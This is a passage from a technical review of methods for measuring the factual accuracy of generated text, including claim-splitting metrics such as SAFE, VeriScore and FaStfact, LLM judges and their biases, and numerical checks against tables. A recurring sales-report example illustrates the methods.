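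SAFE, from 2024, tries to prevent this by combining precision with a crude form of recall. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if S is 0. With K = 6, the full sales report has a precision of 4/7 and a recall of 4/6, which gives 0.62. The one-sentence version gets 0.29. The analyst's version splits into about eight true claims and gets 1.0.

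SAFE also replaces Wikipedia with Google, running up to five searches per claim, and discards claims that a language model labels irrelevant to the question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried this filter on five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. They also note that SAFE's developers checked it against human labels only on FActScore's biographies, though they used it on 38 topics.

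The choice of K is a bigger problem. If K were 4 rather than 6, the same sales report would score 0.73 instead of 0.62. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, object that researchers usually set K to the median or maximum number of claims that the metric extracts from a group of systems. A system's score then depends on which other systems are in the group.

This also favours long answers. Song and colleagues used K = 4 for a set of questions that mostly need short replies. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%), but it made 3.4 claims per answer to Haiku's 5.5 and got the lower score. K is only a number of claims, so any true facts count towards it, including ones the reader didn't need.

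### VeriScore: leaving out what nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE check every statement in a text, including opinions, advice and jokes. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim. Searching for evidence of that is pointless, and counting it as unsupported penalises the text unfairly.

The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that describe one event or state, with whatever details of time and place identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and computes F1@K. It would keep all seven claims in the sales report because they are verifiable, but it would drop a remark that the North had "an encouraging year".

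Song and colleagues tested the two halves of the metric separately. For extraction, three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements (Fleiss' kappa 0.77). The test design somewhat favoured VeriScore, because raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is also the goal of VeriScore's prompt, and because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

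For verification, three annotators judged 320 claims against search results. All three labelled 50 of these and agreed completely on 82% (kappa 0.73). The search results supported 55% of the 320 claims, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported, so a low score may result more from inconclusive search results than from errors in the text.

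These results are from 2024, but researchers still use the metric. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. It sets K to the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used the median number of extracted claims, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

### FaStfact: longer passages and whole web pages

FaStfact, by Wan and colleagues, changes the pipeline in three ways. It extracts claims from long passages, up to the entire answer, instead of sentence by sentence. The model that extracts the claims also immediately judges each one from its own knowledge, and FaStfact accepts the judgement if the model assigns it a high enough probability. FaStfact searches the web only for the remaining claims, and it retrieves whole pages averaging about 7,050 words, whereas earlier metrics used snippets of about 24 words.

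The second change saves a lot of money, but it lets some claims pass without any evidence. This makes it poorly suited to checking faithfulness, where the model's prior knowledge is irrelevant.

To test the metric, Wan and colleagues had people annotate 400 long answers from five collections. They ran each metric with the same language model and compared its average score with the human average of 0.792.

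| Metric | Average score | Gap from the human score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |

FaStfact's verdicts matched people's for 92.9% of claims when the choice was between supported, not supported and irrelevant, and for 85.3% with finer labels.

The gap of 0.012 understates FaStfact's error, though. FaStfact scored biographies too high (0.677 against a human 0.522) and one set of open-ended answers too low (0.774 against 0.889), and these errors partly cancelled out. The gaps for the five collections average about 0.07. The annotators also seem to have corrected FaStfact's list of claims rather than writing their own, since the results include counts of claims they removed, added and revised. That would bring the human score closer to FaStfact's than to its rivals'.

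Wan and colleagues also replaced SAFE's recall with

$$R_{K'} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\gamma|S - K'|}}$$

where K′ is the number of claims that annotators found in that particular answer and γ controls how steeply the score falls. This penalises a metric that extracts the same fact several times. But because K′ comes from the answer itself, a one-sentence answer with one true claim gets full marks again, which is the loophole that SAFE's K was meant to close.

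### Errors that splitting creates

Splitting can change a text's meaning. One answer in the FaStfact study stated that the differences between two types of knowledge "have significant implications" for epistemology. SAFE split this into several claims, including that the differences have implications and that "the implications are significant". The first omits "significant", and nobody could verify the second. If a report said that sales in the South "rose significantly", from €200,000 to €210,000, a splitter might extract only "Sales in the South rose". The metric would count that claim as supported and miss the exaggeration.

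Unresolved pronouns in claims cause trouble mainly in web searches. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm when the evidence is Flaherty's own Wikipedia page, but a search query containing only this claim doesn't identify him.

Relations between facts are hard to preserve when a text is split into claims. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A verifier could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened his reputation. Splitting also can't recover a claim that is implied only by several sentences together. In Thomson and Reiter's basketball example, the sentences together give the false impression that two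 opponents played for the same team.

Trivial claims raise the score. SAFE split one description of a museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If t extra claims are all true, precision rises from S/n to (S + t)/(n + t), where n is the original number of claims. Suppose a splitter also extracted these from the sales report:

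- The North is a region.
- The South is a region.
- Sales in the North rose.
- Sales in the South rose.

The report's precision would rise from 4/7 (0.57) to 8/11 (0.73), and its F1@K with K = 6 from 0.62 to 0.84, even though its text stayed the same.

How often these errors occur depends heavily on the splitter. Wan and colleagues found fault with 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single answer. Two hand checks found far fewer problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the text and 13 that needed context to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a metric for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor. The most common was a slight change of meaning, in five passages. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of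 the 11 passages by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006.

So current models rarely misstate a text when they split it into claims, but they may still pad the list with repeated or trivial ones. The *VetScore* check found one case of uninformative claims, and the other check did not cover repetition or triviality. The claims about Longwood House, for example, could all be faithful to the text and still be padding.

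### How large a claim should be

People and models don't always agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. The annotators who revised InstructGPT's claims for FActScore split 18% of them further and merged 34%.

A verifier may approve a large claim on partial evidence, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found when its splitter left several statements in one claim. Small claims avoid this, but each one adds cost and another chance of error. *MiniCheck* (2024) reported that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller verifiers, at two to four times the cost.

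More recent experiments suggest that the benefit of splitting depends on how complex the claims are. *CREDENCE* (2026) tested a small verifier with and without splitting on five benchmarks. Splitting raised its accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims and by 0.2 points on claims that were already simple. The larger figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes two rules for combining the verdicts on the parts, a majority vote and a rule that rejects the whole claim if any part is false. A majority vote would approve a claim with two true parts and one false one.

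Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence the verifier receives. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) presents a set of real-world claims with separate evidence annotated for each part. Splitting helped when the verifier had this evidence and its verdicts on the parts were reliable. When the evidence was for the claim as a whole, or the verdicts were unreliable, splitting made no difference or did harm. In ordinary use nobody supplies separate evidence for each part, so the less favourable results are probably more realistic.

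*Think Right, Not More*, a 2025 paper on verifying numerical claims, reports that breaking these claims into yes-or-no questions also lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model's reasoning.

There may be no single best claim size. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the effect of claim size varied between verifiers, but a verifier's confidence closely tracked its accuracy at every size. Its method therefore uses that confidence to decide how finely to split. Wan and colleagues instead varied the length of the text given to the splitter. The number of claims came closest to the human count with passages of 28 sentences or more, which suggests that splitting sentence by sentence produces too many claims.

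A score therefore depends on both how the text is split and how the claims are verified. *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical answers, kept the splitting methods fixed and found that changing the verification method greatly changed the score. *EAVer* (2026) separates splitting errors from verification errors by comparing a metric's claims with a list of correct ones before looking at any verdicts. Its F1 score for extraction falls both when the metric misses a claim and when it splits too finely.

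### Human and machine summaries in 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used FaStfact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore to compare human summaries with those of five language models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 11,499 test items came from five datasets: Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks and EU laws in 24 languages. A claim counted as supported if either the source or the web provided evidence for it. Human summaries scored higher on all four metrics, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

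Agreement between the four metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them used GPT-5.4 to split the text and verify the claims. The human summaries were also shorter, and a score based only on precision favours texts that make fewer claims. However, human raters who scored summaries for 1,820 of the items also found the human-written ones more faithful, as well as more informative.

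Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with the source as the only evidence. People still scored 0.063 to 0.065 higher than the models on four datasets. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles about them, the models scored higher, averaging 0.741 compared with 0.689 for people.

They attribute this to science journalists adding true background that the paper leaves out, which a check against the paper alone counts as hallucination. They argue that people usually add outside material to explain something, while models more often make it up, so penalising all such material is unfair to people. They would reserve "hallucination" for claims that no credible source supports, which makes it a matter of factual accuracy, whereas Maynez and colleagues' definition covers anything missing from the source.

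When Liu and colleagues allowed web evidence again, the score for SciNews's human summaries recovered to about the level of the other datasets, which fits this explanation. But they did not label the added claims to see which were true background. Also, the human summaries in SciNews are news articles, so a web search might find the article itself, which could then be counted as evidence for its own claims.

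The right test also depends on what the writer was asked to do. The SciNews prompt invited models to explain technical terms, so a source-only check is too strict there. The prompts for the other four datasets told models not to add anything from outside the source, so a source-only check is fairer for those datasets. Human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher on them.

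## Asking a language model to grade the text or mark its errors

Claim-based metrics use a language model for several small tasks, such as splitting a sentence or checking one claim. An LLM judge does the whole evaluation at once, and adding a new criterion takes a few lines of instructions. But its verdict can also depend on the text's length, which model wrote it, and what the judge learned in training.

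### What a judge receives and returns

The prompt usually contains instructions, the source, the text to be graded, the criteria and a format for the reply. For the sales report, it might include the table, the four sentences, a definition of faithfulness and an instruction to give a score from 1 to 5. The instruction could instead be to list the errors, or to choose the better report if the prompt also includes the analyst's version.

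Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, asked for lists of errors to test programs that describe weather data, phone specifications and ice hockey results, among other things. Their judges copy the exact words that are wrong, give a short reason and choose one of four types. A good judge would return something like this for the sales report:

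| Words marked | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €590,000 | Incorrect fact | The 2025 figures add up to 570 |
| largest | Incorrect fact | Sales rose more in the East |
| €220,000 | Incorrect fact | The table has 210 |
| The table covers four regions | Other | Unnecessary remark |

The other two types are "not checkable", which would apply to a claim about a shop closing, and "misleading", which would apply to a true statement that gives a false impression. Omissions don't count as errors under these instructions.

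A judge can also work without a list of error types. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the most important problem in each of 297 faulty outputs, then grouped the answers into a report for developers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 32B named the same problem as a human annotator in 65% to 69% of cases. All 297 outputs had a problem, so these figures don't show how often a judge would wrongly report one in a good text.

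### G-Eval's weighted score

Judges that return whole numbers produce many ties. G-Eval, a method from 2023, gets finer scores from the same scale. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes out the steps it would take to evaluate a criterion such as coherence. These steps then go into the prompt with the text. Instead of taking the single score the model writes, G-Eval averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each:

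$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)}$$

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two reports:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Report B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The most likely score is 2 for both, but the judge gives A the higher weighted score. For A, the sum is 0.05 + 1.00 + 1.05 + 0.40 = 2.50. *SAGEval* (2024) uses the same formula to deal with ties and skewed scores. The formula helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, because the ties then return.

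Developers can't always see a model's probabilities. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimates them by running the judge 20 times and counting how often each score comes up. With report A's probabilities, an average of 20 runs would typically be off by about 0.17, enough to hide small differences between texts.

### Pairwise comparison and rubrics

Some judges favour whichever text comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order. A text wins if the judge picks it both times. If the judge picks the first text in each run, the order decided the result and the developer can record a tie. Comparing every pair of eight texts this way takes 56 runs, so some studies put all the texts in one prompt, in random order, and ask for a ranking. Preferences and rankings are only relative, so a report with two false figures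 can still beat one with three.

A rubric describes what each score means. For coverage, Song and colleagues defined a score of 5 as including roughly 90–100% of the important content, 3 as 40–70% and 1 as under 10%. Without such descriptions, a judge may be arbitrarily strict or lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a judge in medical education, ExaminerGPT, that marked leniently until it was instructed to mark more strictly.

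Giving a model general criteria may make little difference to how it ranks answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models rank answers to physicians' questions, with and without five criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The two rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs and had the same best answer 87.1% of the time. But each criterion was a single question ("How factually accurate is the response?") with no description of the intermediate scores, so more detailed rubrics could still make a difference.

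### Marking errors in 1,200 descriptions of data

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people at marking errors. They had language models write weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports from fresh data, so that the models being tested could not have seen the texts in training. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked the errors in a test set of 1,200 texts. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 did the same job with the same guidelines. The six categories of error were contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other.

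Two annotators rarely mark exactly the same words, so the scoring gives partial credit for overlap. If A is the set of spans that the model marked and H the set that people marked, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{|a \cap h|}{|a|} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{|a \cap h|}{|h|}$$

where a and h are matching spans and the bars around a span give its length in characters. Suppose a person marks "largest" (7 characters) in the sales report and a model marks "largest rise" (12). Precision is 7/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.74. This is the "soft" score. The "hard" score gives credit only if both annotators also chose the same category, so it would be 0 if one of them had chosen "misleading" and the other "contradictory".

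F1 excludes texts in which neither annotator marked an error, even though the annotators agree perfectly on them. Kasner and colleagues therefore added a separate score for texts where at least one annotator found no errors: 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of errors the other annotator marked. They also used gamma, a measure related to Krippendorff's alpha that accounts for near misses and chance agreement.

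They first tried several prompts on 84 texts they had annotated themselves. The table shows hard F1 and the average number of errors marked per text.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3: F1 | Errors marked | DeepSeek-R1: F1 | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, with a reason for each error | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Without detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Without reasons | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
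| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| With five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |

Detailed guidelines helped both Llama and DeepSeek-R1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning more than halved Llama's F1, because it tended to explain away real errors instead of marking them. The same request barely affected DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before it answers. Including examples helped one model and hurt the other.

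On the full test set, the agreement between models and people was low in absolute terms, with an F1 of 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.18 for Llama 3.3, though Kasner and colleagues describe it as moderate. The crowdworkers didn't agree much with each other either. On texts that two people had annotated, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly matched or exceeded the human level of agreement. Models fell well short of trained annotators on a harder task, marking 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. The best model had a gamma of 0.16, compared with 0.31 for the annotators.

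The researchers then checked some of the annotations without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations fully correct, across both data descriptions and propaganda articles. Of 108 human annotations, all on data descriptions, 45% were correct. Models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. They also marked harmless rounding as misleading and sometimes misread the data, for example by claiming that wind speeds were missing when the data included them.

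So the models were about as good as qualified crowdworkers, but about half of what each group marked was wrong. The check covered only marked errors, so it doesn't show how many errors each group missed. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about 500 dollars with crowdworkers and 3.60 dollars with o3-mini.

### Hotel descriptions, where word overlap did well

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied one-line "highlights" that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. Each of 120 highlights received 19 to 22 usable human judgements on whether it contained an error. The study correlated the share of people who saw an error with several metrics that compare the highlight with the description.

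| Metric | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment (ModernBERT, 2024) | 0.67 |
| Shared words | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU, without the brevity penalty | 0.51 |
| Older entailment models | 0.18 at most |

Counting shared words did almost as well as the best trained model. With only 120 highlights, the 95% interval around 0.63 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so the top few metrics may not differ. Counting shared words probably works here because a highlight is short and an invented detail adds new words. One test item gave a hotel in Dubai a view of the Hudson River, and "Hudson" would not appear in the hotel's description. But word overlap would not catch a highlight that gave the hotel's distance from the marina as its distance from the airport.

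Schmidtová and colleagues tested LLM judges on a different set, 496 new highlights in which two groups of crowdworkers had marked error spans. One group found no error in 288 of the highlights and the other in 287. GPT-4o found no error in only 21, and often gave nonsensical reasons for the errors it marked. o3-mini found no error in 492, although the few errors it marked were accurate. Gemma 3 found no error in 347, the closest to people's overall rate, but rarely marked anything as not checkable. Instructions to be more lenient, with an example of a correct highlight, increased the number of errors marked.

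Word overlap and LLM judges were not tested on the same data, so these results don't show that word overlap is better. The human error spans were also poor. Only 33% of annotators passed both attention checks, and in a sample that experts examined, slightly over half of the marked spans contained no error. The soft F1 between the two human groups was only 0.34 on longer descriptions and 0.28 on shorter ones. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o's F1 with the two groups was 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the groups' F1 with each other, even though it marked twice as many errors.

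The counts are more informative than the overlap. o3-mini performed well on weather forecasts and phone descriptions in Kasner and colleagues' study but marked almost nothing here, so a model's success on one kind of text is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. A developer could have noticed GPT-4o's and o3-mini's extreme counts by reading 20 outputs.

### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

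When human labels are scarce, researchers often check one judge model against another. In an August 2026 study, Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of outputs from 14 systems on five kinds of data. The two judges' error counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 for individual texts and 0.96 for system averages.

The judges agreed less on the types of error. For individual texts, the correlation was 0.68 for incorrect facts, 0.33 for misleading statements and 0.26 for uncheckable ones. In one set of 48 weather reports, GPT-5.1 marked 7 spans as misleading and Gemini marked 57. Although the two judges rank the systems almost identically, a developer using their results to decide what to fix would reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

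Agreement between judges also says little about accuracy, because they can share errors. Suppose that each judge's score is the sum of the true quality, an error common to both judges and an independent error of its own. Let t, c and e be their shares of the variance, with t + c + e = 1. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{judge 1}, \text{judge 2}) = t + c \qquad \mathrm{corr}(\text{judge}, \text{truth}) = \sqrt{t}$$

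If the judges' scores correlate at 0.67 and the judges share no errors, each judge's scores correlate with the truth at 0.82. If shared errors account for 0.37 of the variance in each judge's scores, the truth accounts for only 0.30, and the correlation with the truth falls to 0.55, although the judges still correlate with each other at 0.67. Averaging over many texts reduces the independent errors but not a shared bias towards a particular system, so the judges could share such a bias even with a correlation of 0.96 between system averages.

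Song and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5.1 with three human annotators, all researchers on the project. The correlation between system averages ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phones and weather. Each of the five kinds of data had only four systems, and with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the correlations did, though it is reassuring that all were high. Song and colleagues did not report agreement between GPT-5.1 and people on individual texts, because there were only 12 texts for each system and kind of data.

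Medicine has more comparisons of LLM judges with experts. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies published up to February 2026 that used LLM judges. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of them, most often GPT-4o.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
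| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Language models generally agreed with human judges more on narrow tasks, such as checking single facts in a hospital summary, than on rating counselling. Agreement also depended on the human standard used. In one study, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Such a model might perform well on ordinary examples but miss deliberate or unusual errors.

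### Facts from training can override the reference

A judge should grade against the material in its prompt, but it also has facts from its training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They replaced the reference answers to short-answer questions with wrong ones, for example changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They then wrote one answer to match the original reference and another to match the wrong one, and asked 13 judges whether each answer was correct according to the reference in the prompt.

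The table gives the share of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the effect was largest.

| Judge | Original reference | Unrelated wrong reference | Original reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
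| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The two kinds of replacement used different sets of questions, so each has its own baseline.)

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, about what GPT-4o scored with unrelated references. Llama's 36.2% is lower, so it must also have accepted true answers that contradicted the reference. When the replacement reference matched the answer the judge would have given, the drop almost disappeared, which is good evidence that knowledge from training caused it.

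Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning helped little. Models trained to reason did much better, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the study's four sets of questions, so this is mostly a weakness of older judges. A judge is also arguably right to reject an absurd reference, but GPT-4o lost 22 points even when the references were plausible.

Lee and colleagues tested short reference answers, not source documents. Ramprasad and Wallace altered Wikipedia documents and found a much smaller effect for GPT-4o-mini. The danger probably depends on whether the judge has already learned about the subject. It may well have learned who used to play for a famous team, but it won't have learned a private company's sales figures.

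### Higher ranks for a model's own answers

Ansari and colleagues tested newer judges for bias towards their own output. Eight models each answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without the authors' names. A judge that puts its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the researchers compared its ranking of that answer with the average ranking from the other seven judges:

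$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the model's own judge}$$

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fifth on average, its bias is +3. The average bias across the eight judges was +1.22 places.

| Model | Average rank of its answers | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
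| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Score bias is the same comparison, made with scores on the five criteria. It can show the opposite bias because some judges give everyone lower scores. Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

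The rank biases are not quite comparable either. Opus almost always ranked its own answers first, and the other judges gave them an average rank of about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have been larger than 0.97.

Removing the criteria left the average bias at +1.26 places. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by 0.09 places. Hiding the names therefore does not prevent the bias, which more likely comes from a shared style or a shared idea of what a good answer contains. In a second test, with simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

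A large panel reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Sol's answers had a slightly better average rank than Sonnet's (4.30 against 4.39). Leaving out each model's verdicts on its own answers would change these averages to about 4.67 and 4.47 and reverse the order.

The study's main gap is that the physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whether a model's own judge or the rest of the panel was closer to expert opinion. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also warns that simply comparing scores can make real differences in quality look like favouritism.

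Two other studies found little or no such bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for human ratings of the same answers and found no significant family preference for answers by Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, frontier judges did not consistently pass more answers from their own family. The studies may differ because a judge ranking eight mostly good answers has to decide on small matters of style, while a judge deciding whether an answer is unsafe does not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same bias in judges that score images, strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o.

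### Length, style and blurred criteria

Ansari and colleagues' eight judges also ranked longer answers higher. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places and 0.59 points out of 5, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Longer answers may deserve some of this gain, since they can be more complete. But completeness can't explain the results of an earlier experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, in which long answers still scored highly when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

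Judges can also respond to cues unrelated to whether an answer is right. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added such cues to factual questions. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% for DeepSeek-V3 with an appeal to authority to 97.0% for Kimi K2.5 with a distraction, and every model fell below 91% on at least one kind of cue. When a model from the same family checked the verdicts, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on the authority cue rose only from 66.5% to 74.0%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue.

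When a judge scores several criteria, one may affect its score for another. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges gave fluent writing higher scores despite factual errors, and rated clearly organised text as more complete and assertive text as more expert. On summaries of clinical documents, judges were poor at detecting hallucination and redundancy, and sometimes agreed with experts less well than BERTScore did. This evidence comes mostly from older judges and from studies with other aims, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is now. Developers can test their own judge by changing only the South's figure in a correct report, from €210,000 to €220,000. The accuracy score should fall, and the fluency score should stay the same.

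## Checking numbers, calculations and comparisons against data

When the source is a table, a program can check a figure by recalculating it instead of using a model to judge whether it looks right. The arithmetic is easy and gives the same result every time, but it is harder to work out which cells and which operation a sentence refers to. The metrics in this section mostly go wrong at that step.

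### What a check has to do

Some numerical statements take much more work to check than others. The first four examples below are true of the sales table, and the last is debatable.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Sales in the South were €210,000 in 2025 | One cell |
| Rounding and units | The South sold about €0.2 million in 2025 | One cell, a conversion and a tolerance |
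| Calculation | Total sales in 2025 were €570,000 | Several cells and a formula |
| Comparison or ranking | The East grew most | The same calculation for every region |
| Trend | Sales in the West are falling | A series of values and a rule for what counts as falling |

The usual tolerance for rounding is half a unit in the last digit. "€0.2 million" gives sales to the nearest €0.1 million, so it fits any value from €150,000 to €250,000. That range includes the flawed report's €220,000, so rounding can hide a copying mistake.

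A correct calculation can still mislead readers if it is the wrong one to report. Total sales grew by 1.8%, but the average of the four regions' growth rates is 9.1%, because it gives the small East's 50% rise the same weight as the much larger West's 44% fall. "Average growth of 9%" is arithmetically correct, but most readers would think the company had grown by 9%. Claims about trends can also mislead. Two years of data show that sales in the West fell, but this is weak evidence that they are still falling.

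Some numerical errors involve words rather than digits. For a 2021 competition to find factual errors, Thomson and Reiter gave entrants 60 annotated basketball stories, which contained 474 wrong numbers. Of these, 130 were written as words and 34 were "a" or "an" meaning one, so a program that searches only for digits would miss at least a third of them. The stories contained 23 wrong uses of "double-double", which a program can check because the term has an exact definition (ten or more in exactly two of five categories, such as points and rebounds). They also contained 40 wrong uses of "led", which are harder to check because a player can lead in points but not in rebounds.

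### Matching numbers and looking up facts

The simplest metrics check whether the numbers in a text also appear somewhere else. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Long Text and Multi-Table Summarization*, used this approach for summaries of companies' annual reports. Let H be the set of numbers in the generated summary, S the set in the reference and D the set in the source. Then

$$\text{number precision} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H|} \qquad \text{number coverage} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|D \cap S|}$$

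and the harmonic mean of the two gives a combined score, number selection.

Leaving out the years, the flawed sales report contains five numbers in digits (590, 120, 150, 200 and 220). The analyst's reference contains six (570, 560, 80, 120, 160 and 90), four of which are in the table. Only 120 appears in both texts, so precision is 1/5, coverage is 1/4 and number selection is 0.22. That match is a coincidence, as it was for ROUGE. The true sentence "Sales in the South rose from €200,000 to €210,000" would score zero because the analyst didn't mention the South.

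The coverage formula can also give scores above 1, because its denominator leaves out reference numbers that the writer had to calculate, such as the total of 570, but its numerator counts them if they appear correctly in the summary. An exact copy of the analyst's version would have a coverage of 6/4, or 1.5.

These scores measure whether a summary includes the same numbers an expert chose, which is closer to relevance than to accuracy. Liu and colleagues wrote that the field still needed metrics for factual correctness.

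Relation Generation, the 2017 metric that Thomson and Reiter tested, also checks what each number refers to. It pairs the names and numbers in a sentence, and a trained model predicts what each number measures, such as points or rebounds. The metric then looks up the result in the game data. A version for the sales report could extract "South, sales in 2025, 220" and find that the table has 210. It couldn't check the total, which has no cell in the table, and it wouldn't test the word "largest". The metric also can't check anything the model misses, which helps explain its low recall on the basketball stories.

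### Turning sentences into queries and programs

To test a calculation or comparison, a metric can translate the sentence into a query and run it on the table. For the claim about the North, the query would find the region r with the largest difference between its sales s in the two years:

$$\arg\max_{r}\,(s_{r,2025} - s_{r,2024}) = \text{East}$$

The answer is not the North, so the claim is false.

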